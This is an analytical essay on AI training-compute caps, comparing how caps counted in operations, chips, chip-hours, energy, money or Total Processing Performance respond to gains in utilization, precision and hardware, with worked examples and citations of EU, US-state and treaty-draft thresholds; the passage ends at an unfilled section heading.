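# How the metric of an AI training cap decides whether systems efficiency erodes it

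## Training caps and systems efficiency

A training cap limits how large an AI training run may be. Several proposals for international agreements on advanced AI rely on such a cap. Their drafters can state the limit in arithmetic operations, chips, hours of chip use, electricity or money. The choice of unit matters because engineers keep finding ways to get more arithmetic out of the same hardware. Software that reduces chips' idle time lets a developer fit a larger run under some of these limits, but only makes the permitted run quicker or cheaper under others.

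A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, which consists of a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During the run, chips pass a batch of training data through the model, compare the output with a target, calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat with the next batch. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of these operations is the standard measure of a run's size.

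The total number of operations needed to train a standard language model is easy to approximate. *Estimation*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a rule of six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. Two of the six, a multiplication and an addition, are for the forward pass, which produces the output, and the other four are for the backward pass, which traces the error. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains once on 7.3 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.1 × 10^24 operations.

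FLOP counts operations, while FLOP/s measures operations per second. The two are easy to confuse, and proposals use both. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) mention 10^20 FLOP/s as a typical figure for regulating a cluster of chips and 10^25 FLOP as one for regulating a training run. Such a cluster would hold about 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and, at 40% of its maximum speed, would complete a 10^25 FLOP run in just under three days. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) distinguishes "FLOP caps", which limit the operations an actor may use, from "hardware caps", which limit the combined FLOP/s of the equipment an actor may own. His example of a hardware cap, 5,000 trillion operations per second, amounts to five H100s.

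### Caps and reporting thresholds

People who propose caps want to keep certain models from ever being built. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips and their use that would make training above a critical size infeasible as well as illegal. They concede that computation is only a proxy for danger. They argue for limiting it anyway because tests of dangerous capabilities miss the failures nobody thought to test for, and because regulators can limit the computation used to train a model before the model exists.

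*The Closing Window* (2026) considers a training-cap regime modelled on a 2025 draft treaty. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would undermine the limit. The paper's examples are research that increases general AI capabilities and research on distributed training, which spreads a run over separate sites. Whether faster matrix multiplication would also undermine the limit depends on what the cap measures.

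The computation rules now in law in the European Union and several American states set reporting thresholds rather than caps. A developer who crosses one takes on duties but may carry on training. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act (consolidated text, AI Act Service Desk), regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which places it in the law's systemic risk category. The provider must then notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers above it must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for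 managing catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same threshold, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), and Illinois also requires annual outside audits.

The word "threshold" causes some confusion because the literature uses it both for caps, which prohibit an activity above a certain level, and for rules that require a licence or monitoring above that level. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements, calls the first kind strict thresholds and the second regulated thresholds.

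Efficiency affects reporting thresholds and caps differently. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, treats a reporting threshold as an easy-to-apply first filter that picks out models for closer examination. If better engineering lets more developers cross the threshold, more of them file reports, and the filter still works. A cap, by contrast, limits the allowed run, which is the number of operations in the largest legal training run. Engineering that raises the allowed run loosens the cap without anyone amending the rule.

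### The four factors

The size of a run follows from the hardware by one multiplication:

**operations = chips × peak performance × utilization × time**

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give this as one of two ways to estimate the computation used to train a model. The other is to count operations from the model's design and data, as in the six-operations rule above. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, a 2020 image model whose developer reported that training took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100. The V100, an older NVIDIA chip, can do 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Epoch AI assumed that the run achieved 30% of that speed, which gives about 8.1 × 10^21 operations over 2,500 days of 86,400 seconds each.

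*Chips* are the processors assigned to the run. A developer gets more by buying or renting them, and software does not change the number.

*Peak performance* is the most operations per second that one chip can do. It depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number, and is usually higher for shorter formats such as 8-bit (FP8) than for 16-bit (FP16). Moving a run to lower precision therefore raises peak performance without new hardware. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models and *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, both recommend counting every operation equally whatever its precision, so lower-precision operations still count in full.

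*Utilization* is the share of peak performance that the run achieves in useful operations. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large distributed runs at 30–50%. Most of the shortfall is waiting. A chip can multiply numbers only as fast as they arrive from its memory, and a chip working with thousands of others has to pause until their results come over the network. Most systems engineering is an attack on one of these waits:

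- A kernel is a small program that carries out one computation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a chip. A better kernel moves less data in and out of memory for the same arithmetic.
- A compiler translates the developer's code into kernels. A good one merges steps so that intermediate results never leave the chip.
- Networking work shortens the exchange of data between chips, or schedules it to happen while they are computing.
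- Reliability work reduces the hours lost to broken chips and to restarts from a saved copy of the model.

*Time* here is the length of the run from start to finish, including stoppages, so an outage lowers utilization. Someone who measures utilization only over the hours of actual progress has to subtract outages from the time instead. The product of time and utilization is the same either way, but a utilization figure is hard to interpret without knowing which convention was used.

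Utilization counts only "useful" computation. Developers short of memory often discard intermediate results and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. This recomputation keeps a chip busy but adds nothing to the model, and both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum leave it out of the count. A chip can therefore run all day and still show modest utilization. Utilization is also a fraction of the chip's peak speed, which depends on numerical precision. If a developer switches to a format with twice the peak speed and utilization falls from 40% to 30%, the run is still 1.5 times as fast.

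The number of training operations calculated from a model's design does not depend on hardware. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 7.3 trillion tokens takes 3.1 × 10^24 operations on any chip. For a given model and dataset, higher utilization therefore reduces the time or the number of chips needed. The run gets bigger only if the developer uses the gain to train a bigger model or use more data, and whether that is legal depends on the metric of the cap.

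### Systems efficiency and algorithmic efficiency

Systems efficiency is the number of operations a developer gets per unit of hardware, time, energy or money through software and engineering. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a model gains per operation. Improving either makes AI development cheaper, and people often discuss them together, but only algorithmic efficiency changes how much capability a model gains from a fixed number of operations.

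FlashAttention, a kernel from 2022, is a clear example of systems efficiency. Attention is the step in which a language model relates each token in a passage to the others. The straightforward way to compute it is to write a very large table of intermediate values to the chip's main memory and read it back. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory, so it never has to store the whole table. This shortens training without changing the resulting model. Barnett classes FlashAttention among the more efficient implementations of mathematically equivalent operations. He points out that developers do not need a large training run to check that such a method works, because the result would be identical.

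Mixture-of-experts designs are an example of algorithmic efficiency. The developer divides parts of the network into many "experts" and routes each token through only a few of them. The model can then hold far more parameters than it uses on any one token, and Epoch AI counts only the operations in the active experts. When the design works well, the developer reaches a given capability with fewer operations. Barnett, relying on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, says that algorithmic improvements reduce the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year.

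Systems and algorithmic gains are not always easy to separate. Barnett groups FlashAttention with new model designs as "algorithmic innovations" because he wants to know how much computation researchers need to develop either. Lower precision is also a borderline case. It yields more operations per second, but rounding errors can make the model learn slightly less from each operation, in which case part of the systems gain offsets an algorithmic loss.

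The AI Act treats algorithmic progress and hardware efficiency alike, directing the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary in the light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim calls the mention of hardware efficiency somewhat misplaced. He argues that more efficient hardware makes a given number of operations cheaper, while algorithmic progress changes what those operations can produce, so only algorithmic progress bears directly on where the threshold should be. This seems right about capability, and it applies to systems software too. A model trained with 10^25 operations is no more dangerous because its developer paid half as much for them. Cost is still worth watching for a weaker reason, which Heim also acknowledges. As operations get cheaper, more organisations can afford to reach the threshold.

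Algorithmic progress weakens every cap considered here, whatever its unit, because none of the units measures capability. Systems progress is selective.

### One run and five caps

A single example makes the comparison concrete. A developer trains a model on 1,000 H100s for 90 days. Each chip has a peak performance of 990 trillion FP16 operations per second, and the run achieves 40% utilization. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so

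1,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^24 operations.

This is roughly the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading open Chinese model of late 2024. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts that computation at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's reporting threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

Now suppose that a regulator wants to permit this run and nothing larger. Five different caps would do it.

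| Metric | Cap that just permits the run | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3.1 × 10^24 | the identity above |
| Chips, with a time limit | 1,000 H100s for 90 days | the hardware itself |
| Chip-hours | 2.16 million | 1,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours |
| Energy | 864 MWh | 2.16 million chip-hours × 400 W |
| Spending | $4.32 million | 2.16 million chip-hours × $2 |

A chip-hour is one chip reserved or used for one hour. A developer could use 2.16 million chip-hours by running 2,000 chips for 45 days, which the cap on chips would forbid.

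The 400 W per chip and $2 per chip-hour are assumptions, and the 400 W is low, since NVIDIA rates the H100 at 700 W. To estimate a training run's power, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rating by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and, for 2025, by a further 1.08 for cooling and other building overhead. That comes to about 1,380 W per chip and 2,970 MWh for the whole run, more than three times the figure in the table. An energy cap would therefore have to specify whether it measures energy at the chip, the server or the building. The exact wattage matters less when comparing caps, provided the same wattage is used for both. The $2 price is closer to published figures. Heim assumed $1.80 for an hour of an H100 in 2024 and called that optimistic. The price covers only computing, not salaries or the experiments that precede a final run.

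When the regulator sets the five caps, the largest model a developer could train with this hardware, these prices and this software is the same under each. But only the first row of the calculation uses the 40% utilization figure. The number of chips, the hours, the electricity and the bill depend on the hardware and the length of the training run, not on how much useful arithmetic the chips do.

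Suppose next that the developer's engineers spend a year improving kernels, networking and reliability, and utilization rises from 40% to 60%. The chips stay the same, as do their price and power draw for now, but each chip does 50% more useful operations per second. How large a run does each of the five caps now permit?

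## Caps counted in operations

Under a cap on operations, higher utilization lets the developer in the example finish a run sooner but not make it larger. The limit is 3.1 × 10^24 operations at any utilization. At 40% utilization, the 1,000 chips do 3.96 × 10^17 useful operations per second and reach the limit after 90 days. At 60%, they do 5.94 × 10^17 and reach it after 60 days. If all 1,000 chips kept running at 60% until day 90, the run would total 4.6 × 10^24 operations, 50% more than the cap allows.

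Utilization doesn't change the size of the allowed run because the cap fixes the total number of operations. When one of the four factors behind that total goes up, another has to come down. The developer can use higher utilization to finish sooner, or keep the 90 days and use 667 chips. New hardware doesn't change the allowed run either. Chips with ten times the peak performance would finish it in nine days at 40% utilization.

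The developer still benefits from the 30 days saved. It can fit six 60-day runs into a year instead of four 90-day runs, and it can also use the time for small experiments in search of better algorithms. Better algorithms raise the capability of a capped run, so faster systems can indirectly loosen an operation cap by speeding up research, and a limit on the size of each run doesn't prevent this.

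### Operation limits in treaty drafts and EU law

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the work of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Its Article IV contains three limits:

- States would ban any training run above 10^24 operations.
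- They would ban post-training above 10^23 operations. Post-training is further training of a model after its main run, and the term here includes any training of a model that predates the agreement.
- Runs above 10^22 operations would need approval. The developer would submit the training code, an estimate of total operations and supervised access to the data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to agree in writing before training began.

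Developers could train without oversight below 10^22 operations. The example run uses 3.1 × 10^24 operations, about three times the ban's limit of 10^24. Its 1,000 chips would reach that limit after 29 days at 40% utilization and in less than 20 days at 60%.

The separate limit on post-training addresses existing models. MIRI's drafters estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments cannot stop people from using them, but governments can still try to prevent large modifications.

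The drafters would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They chose operations because the number of operations is relatively easy to define and measure, and existing models give some evidence about which amounts are safe. The notes to Article IV cite an arms control precedent, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit of this kind prevents disputes over vaguer language. Counting operations also makes the cap resistant to gains in systems efficiency, though the notes do not give this as a reason.

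Algorithmic progress worries the drafters more. To leave a buffer, they set the ban at 10^24 operations, slightly below the training computation of near-frontier open models of 2025. In a post on the thresholds, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this a gamble that this much computation will not be enough to build superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts. It expects the agreement to start in one or two years. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a model trained at the limit after two years would be as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^24 operations today. The institute suspects that the recent rate is faster.

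An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), sets the same main limit. States would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 operations and regulate systems above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21. *Taking control* (2023), a companion policy paper, explains that an international body would update the ban, partly because new techniques keep making models more powerful at a given amount of computation. The treaty defines "algorithmic improvement" as anything that reduces the time or cost of developing advanced AI, which would cover a faster kernel, but none of its articles uses the term to impose a duty.

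*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports one by Bilge that would prohibit development above 2.5 × 10^25 operations until adequate safety measures exist. This threshold is 25 times MIRI's limit, a much larger difference than most of the counting disputes described below could produce.

The EU's figure of 10^25 operations is a reporting threshold, not a cap, but it counts the *cumulative* computation used for training. Counting this way would close a possible gap in MIRI's limit on post-training, which applies to each run. Article IV does not settle whether successive runs on the same model add up. If they do not, a developer whose software becomes 50% faster can fit three post-training runs of 10^23 operations on the same model into the time that two used to take.

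Second, a clause lets the Commission amend the threshold as technology develops. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that it does this through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The stated aim is to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, which could mean raising or lowering it. A regulator might lower it as algorithms improve, to keep catching the same capability, or raise it as training runs grow, to catch only the leading models.

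Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, favour the second aim. They suggest that the threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. At the growth rates they observed, this would mean raising it regularly to match a four- to five-fold annual increase in training computation. This makes sense for a reporting threshold, since the regulator has limited staff. It would be self-defeating in a cap, because cheaper and faster operations help developers plan larger runs, and a limit amended to keep up with those plans would rise with systems efficiency. MIRI's version avoids this problem in its rule for urgent changes. The head of the agreement's technical body could alter the limits at once, but only where inaction would pose a security risk, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it.

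### Useful operations and executed operations

So far "operations" has meant useful operations, the ones that a standard calculation of the model's training requires. A regulator could instead count every operation that the chips execute. Systems engineering affects the difference between the two totals.

The usual way to count useful operations is the formula from the previous section, 6 × parameters × training tokens. It has no term for software, so two developers who train the same model on the same data get the same total, even if one developer's kernels run twice as fast or waste half their arithmetic. Systems engineering therefore doesn't change the size of the run allowed under a cap that uses this formula.

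A count of executed operations differs because it includes any unnecessary work the software does. Recomputation is the largest ordinary example. If the developer stores no intermediate results and repeats the whole forward pass to recover them, each training step takes eight operations per parameter per token, of which only six are useful.

If the cap of 3.1 × 10^24 applies to executed operations, a developer using full recomputation can train the 70-billion-parameter model on about 5.5 trillion tokens. If engineers then manage to keep all the intermediate results in memory, perhaps by spreading them over more chips, they no longer need to repeat the forward pass, and the same cap permits 7.3 trillion tokens, a third more. Developers often repeat only part of the forward pass. If they repeat a fraction *r* of it, training takes 6 + 2*r* operations per parameter per token, and eliminating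 the repetition raises the number of tokens allowed by a fraction *r*/3.

A cap that counts every executed operation would penalize the use of FlashAttention, even though it speeds up training. This kernel never stores the full attention table, so the chip has to recalculate the values during the backward pass. Recalculating them takes less time than fetching the table would, but the extra operations count toward the cap. A developer who had plenty of time but was close to the limit might therefore prefer a slower kernel that stores the table.

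Attention can also be computed with fewer operations. It uses a table of scores that relate tokens to one another. A language model learns to predict each token from those before it, so the entries that relate a token to later ones, about half of the table, are unused. A simple kernel calculates the whole table and discards that half, while a better one skips the blocks that contain only unused entries.

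The saving grows with the length of the training passages. A typical 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers. With passages of 8,192 tokens, calculating the full table adds about 15% to the count from the six-operations formula, and calculating only the useful half adds about 8%. Skipping the other half would therefore enlarge the allowed run by 7%. With passages of 131,072 tokens, the increase would be about 55%.

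The six-operations formula leaves out the attention table, which matters little while most passages are short. Erben and colleagues compared it with a more detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mainly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on passages of 131,000. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and the detailed one 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. If developers moved most of their training to long passages, a regulator would need the detailed formula and would have to specify whether to count the whole attention table or half of it. The count would not depend on the kernel in either case.

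Strassen's method goes further by reducing the arithmetic in matrix multiplication itself. The ordinary way to multiply two matrices, each split into four blocks, takes eight multiplications of blocks. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, plus some extra additions that add relatively little work when the blocks are large. The count of executed operations would fall by almost an eighth, so a cap on that count would allow a training run up to 14% larger. Applying the method again inside each block would bring the gain to about 31%. Developers seldom use such methods for training, partly because they increase rounding errors, but a tight cap on executed operations would make them more attractive.

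Chip failures also add a little repeated work, because after each one the developer goes back to the last saved copy of the model and redoes the training since then. Erben and colleagues report that failures every three hours during the training of Llama 3 reduced utilization by only an estimated 1%, and part of that loss must have been idle time rather than repeated arithmetic.

| Engineering change | Growth of the allowed run under a formula count | Growth under an executed count |
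|---|---|---|
| Higher utilization through less waiting | none | none |
| Removing full recomputation | none | 33% |
| Skipping unused attention blocks, passages of 8,192 tokens | none | 7% |
| Skipping unused attention blocks, passages of 131,072 tokens | none | 55% |
| One application of Strassen's method | none | up to 14% |
| Avoiding repeated work after chip failures | none | up to 1% |

Engineering that makes operations faster therefore does not erode an operation cap, but engineering that makes some operations unnecessary can erode a cap on executed operations. This erosion is limited, because at ordinary passage lengths the gains in the table multiply to about 65%, and a developer can collect each of them only once, apart from further rounds of Strassen's method. Algorithmic progress at a factor of three per year produces the same gain in less than six months.

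Some of the texts are clearer than others about which of the two counts they use. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum count useful operations, since both leave out recomputation and accept estimates based on the model's design.

MIRI's draft is less clear. It defines FLOP by "the number of mathematical operations done" and refers to "total operations", which most naturally includes repeated ones. Neither the definitions nor Article IV mentions recomputation. Read literally, the draft would let a developer who recomputed the full forward pass perform only 7.5 × 10^23 useful operations before reaching the ban. The drafters may not have intended this, and since they leave several technical definitions to annexes, one sentence in an annex could exclude recomputation. The 2023 treaty sets its thresholds by the computation "required to develop" a system, which fits a count of useful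 operations better, but the treaty has no counting rule.

For a cap, the formula is the better choice. Counting executed operations penalises harmless repetition and rewards developers for removing it. The count also depends on details unrelated to the model. Erben and colleagues note that driver settings, compiler optimisations and the chip's instruction set can all affect it. Heim also recommends formulas, although he thinks exact accuracy is not critical because training runs grow by orders of magnitude. That holds for a reporting threshold that developers pass on their way to larger runs. Under a cap, many developers would stop just below the limit, where a difference of a third would decide whether a run is legal.

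Error margins can also loosen a cap. The Commission accepts estimates that providers judge accurate to within 30%. If a cap of 3.1 × 10^24 operations came with that tolerance, a developer could report a run at the limit while performing 4.0 × 10^24. The extra 30% is nearly as large as the gain from removing full recomputation, and it requires no engineering. The Frontier Model Forum is stricter about simplifications in the formula, which it accepts if together they change the total by less than 5%.

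A formula has to fit the training method. A parameter that the developer holds fixed during training takes four operations per token instead of six. A formula that doesn't fit causes larger errors when a model generates its own training material. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that learned from games against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues. A formula that covered only the training step would miss more than 99% of the computation.

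The Commission deals with this by also counting the operations used to generate data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the operations for all 100 count, unless the resulting data are publicly accessible. Suppose the model generates its own samples, using two operations per parameter per token for the forward pass. Each token kept then requires 20 operations per parameter for generation, including the discarded samples, and six for training, a total of 26. Faster generation software does not change this total. A better selection method that kept 20 samples in every 100 would reduce it to 16, but that is an algorithmic gain. A regulator can therefore extend the formula to new training methods without making it depend on how efficiently the code runs, provided that each stage of training has its own term.

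### How to count operations at lower precision

The effect of lower numerical precision also depends on how the cap counts operations. Chips can usually do twice as many operations per second when each number has half as many bits. If the cap counts an FP8 operation the same as an FP16 operation, the extra speed only shortens the run. If it counts each FP8 operation as half an operation, the cap allows twice as many of them, and the extra speed lets developers do a larger run in the same time.

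Three counting rules are possible:

- *Equal count.* Each operation counts as one at any precision. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum use this rule.
- *Bit-weighted count.* An operation counts in proportion to its number of bits. With FP16 as the standard, an FP8 operation counts as half and an FP32 operation as two.
- *The higher of the two.* MIRI's draft counts either the equivalent number of FP16 operations or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

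MIRI's drafters do not define "equivalent". Weighting by bits is the natural interpretation, since their chip rating, Total Processing Performance, also multiplies operations by bit length. The table applies the three rules to the example run. The model and data are the same in every row, so the chips always perform 3.1 × 10^24 operations.

| Precision of the run | Equal count | Bit-weighted count | MIRI's rule |
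|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| FP16 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| FP8 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| FP4 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 0.8 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 |

Under a bit-weighted cap of 3.1 × 10^24, a developer who switched from FP16 to FP8 could perform 6.2 × 10^24 operations. Switching to FP4 would allow 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU's reporting threshold. The equal count and MIRI's rule would hold the developer to 3.1 × 10^24 in both cases.

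In this respect, the bit-weighted cap behaves like a limit on chip time. An H100 does 1,980 trillion FP8 operations per second, twice its FP16 rate. If utilization stays at 40%, the 1,000 chips finish the original run in 45 days in FP8 and the doubled run in 90. The developer uses the same chips for the same 90 days as before but trains with twice as many operations.

The weight given to an FP8 operation should reflect what it contributes to the model, and the evidence favours equal weight over half weight, at least for the formats in common use. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained in FP32 performs only marginally better than one trained in FP16 with the same number of operations. The Frontier Model Forum likewise regards the total number of operations as the main driver of capability. At very low precision, where rounding errors may matter more, equal weight could slightly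 overstate the size of the run, but for a cap this errs on the side of caution.

MIRI's rule counts low-precision operations at full weight and high-precision operations at more than full weight. A calculation in its notes confirms that FP8 operations count in full. It gives 7.3 days for 16 H100s running in FP8 at 50% utilization to reach 10^22 operations, whereas at half weight they would take 14.6 days. The extra weight for FP32 has little practical effect, because developers already have good reasons to avoid that format for most arithmetic.

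MIRI's rule is ambiguous for runs that mix formats, as most do. A regulator could apply "whichever is higher" to each operation or to the run as a whole. Suppose that 95% of the operations in the example are in FP8 and 5% in FP32. If the rule is applied to each operation, the FP8 operations count once and the FP32 operations twice, for a total of 3.2 × 10^24. If it is applied to the whole run, the total is the actual number of operations, 3.1 × 10^24, because that is higher than the FP16-equivalent figure of 1.8 × 10^24. The 5% difference would matter only to a developer very close to the limit.

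The 2023 treaty has a more serious problem, because it defines floating-point operations as single-precision (32-bit) and has no rule for converting other formats. Read literally, it would count almost nothing in a modern training run, since developers do most of the arithmetic in 16 bits or fewer. A regulator might instead convert everything to 32-bit equivalents, so that an FP16 operation counts as half and an FP8 operation as a quarter. The example run would then count as 1.5 × 10^24 operations in FP16, which is over the treaty's limit of 10^24, and as 0.8 × 10^24 in FP8, which is under it. Under MIRI's draft, which has the same limit, the FP8 run would count as three times the limit.

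Integer arithmetic also needs a rule, because chips can train models with whole numbers. The AI Act measures computation only in floating-point operations. Heim recommends that legislators write just "operations", and the now-revoked US Executive Order 14110 referred to "integer or floating-point operations". MIRI's phrase "mathematical operations" covers both, and the Frontier Model Forum's advice mentions integers explicitly.

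Designs that use extremely low precision weaken a cap on operations the most. In BitNet, a model design from 2023, each parameter takes so few values that the chip can replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that for large models like this, the coefficient in the formula could fall from 6 to as little as 0.16. At 0.16, a cap of 3.1 × 10^24 would permit a run more than 37 times as large, measured by parameters × tokens.

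The study, however, gets the figure of 0.16 by dividing six by 38.3, the ratio of the energy used by an FP16 multiplication and addition to the energy used by BitNet's operations. A regulator who adopted the figure would therefore be applying an energy measure while calling it an operation count. If additions count in full, as they do under the Commission's rule, replacing a multiplication and an addition with a single addition halves the operation count, so the allowed run can at most double.

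## Caps on chips and chip-hours

Under a cap on hardware, better software allows a larger training run. If the developer in the example may use 1,000 H100s for 90 days, raising utilization from 40% to 60% increases the run from 3.1 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^24 operations. Both runs are legal because the cap limits the hardware, not the number of operations it performs.

Better kernels can erode the cap only so far, because utilization cannot exceed 100%. A developer who starts at 40% can enlarge the run by at most a factor of 2.5, to 7.7 × 10^24 operations. Newer chips, shorter number formats and longer runs have no such limit, and each can add more operations than better kernels unless the regulator also holds it fixed.

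### Counting chips

The simplest hardware cap limits the number of chips. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building AI more capable than people, describes a way to build such a cap into the hardware. Each chip would connect only to chips on an approved list, which limits how many can work together. A cap like this doesn't limit the chips' generation, the precision of their arithmetic, their utilization or the length of the run.

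The length of a training run matters most at first, because a developer can extend a run without buying or inventing anything. In 180 days, 1,000 H100s perform 6.2 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilization and 9.2 × 10^24 at 60%. In a year, they perform 1.2 × 10^25 at 40% and 1.9 × 10^25 at 60%, both above the EU's reporting threshold.

Developers have a reason not to train for years, because a rival who starts later can use better algorithms. The best run length can be roughly estimated from the factor of three per year for algorithmic progress. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date and cannot change the algorithms once the run has begun. A run of *L* years provides operations in proportion to *L*, but its algorithms are *L* years old at the end, which divides the value of each operation by 3^*L*. The run's total value is then proportional to *L* / 3^*L*, which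 is highest when *L* is 1/ln 3, or about 11 months. By this measure, an 11-month run provides nearly 1.8 times as much value as a 90-day run on the same chips. A chip cap without a time limit would therefore tend to produce runs of most of a year, with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilization and 1.7 × 10^25 at 60%.

Caps on chips and chip-hours also don't account for increases in chip speed. NVIDIA's newer B200 does about 2,250 trillion FP16 operations per second, 2.3 times as many as the H100. If the developer replaces 1,000 H100s with 1,000 B200s, the 90-day run grows to 7.0 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilization and 1.05 × 10^25 at 60%.

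What counts as one chip is unclear. A B200 has two large pieces of silicon in one package, and the company Cerebras sells a processor that takes up an entire silicon wafer, which other manufacturers would cut into dozens of chips. Manufacturers could respond to a cap on the number of chips by making each chip bigger.

The regulator also has to decide whether the cap applies to one run or to everything a developer owns. Barnett's hardware caps apply to everything a developer owns. They restrict experiments and the running of finished models along with training, but they let efficiency gains in one activity benefit another. Suppose a cap allows a developer to own 1,500 H100s, and the developer uses 500 to answer customers' requests and the rest for training. If engineers halve the number of chips needed to answer requests, 250 become free for training. The 90-day run then grows from 3.1 × 10^24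 to 3.9 × 10^24 operations, although the training software is no better.

### H100-equivalents and Total Processing Performance

To close the gap for newer chips, a regulator can count computing capacity instead of chips. One unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of a single H100. Another is Total Processing Performance (TPP), a rating from American export controls. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The table gives approximate speeds and TPP ratings for three generations of NVIDIA chips.

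| Chip | FP16 speed | FP8 speed | FP4 speed | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | not supported | not supported | 4,992 | 0.32 |
| H100 | 990 | 1,980 | not supported | 15,840 | 1 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 36,000 | 2.27 |

A cap of 15.84 million TPP permits 1,000 H100s, about 3,170 A100s or 440 B200s. These clusters have the same combined peak speed in FP16, so a developer gains nothing by switching to newer chips. Better software and extra time still enlarge the run, just as they do under a cap on the number of chips.

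Lower precision also enlarges the run without raising the chip's TPP rating, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. An H100 does 990 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 1,980 trillion in FP8, so its rating is 15,840 in both cases (990 × 16 and 1,980 × 8). A developer with 1,000 H100s who moves from FP16 to FP8 can therefore perform 6.2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days at 40% utilization, or 9.2 × 10^24 at 60%, while the cluster stays at 15.84 million TPP. With 440 B200s in FP4, the totals would be 1.2 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^25. Real runs seldom achieve the full doubling, because faster arithmetic leaves the chips waiting longer for data.

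TPP is useful in export control because it roughly measures how many bits a chip can process per second, which on most chips changes little from one number format to another. A manufacturer therefore can't lower a chip's rating by optimising it for shorter numbers. The same property is a weakness in a training cap, because a TPP limit has the same effect as a bit-weighted operation count. MIRI's draft avoids bit-weighting in its training limits but uses TPP to define the largest unmonitored cluster, 16 H100s.

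TPP also doesn't measure memory. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and its TPP is practically the same. An H100 can fetch about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, so it has to do almost 300 FP16 operations per byte to run at peak speed. An H200 can fetch 4.8 trillion bytes per second and needs only about 200. A computation with 200 operations per byte would therefore run at about 70% of peak speed on an H100 and could approach peak speed on an H200. Under a TPP cap, a developer would buy chips with the fastest memory and connect them with the fastest network, because neither counts toward the cap.

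A regulator could try to correct for this. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss two relevant measures: arithmetic intensity, which is the ratio of arithmetic operations to memory operations, and the bandwidth of the connections between chips. They conclude that such measures could inform secondary checks but are too complex and variable to serve as the main trigger. This is a fair judgement, since the right correction would depend on the model as well as the chip. Under a simple rating, however, the developer keeps any gains it can get from higher utilization.

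### The American rule of November 2026

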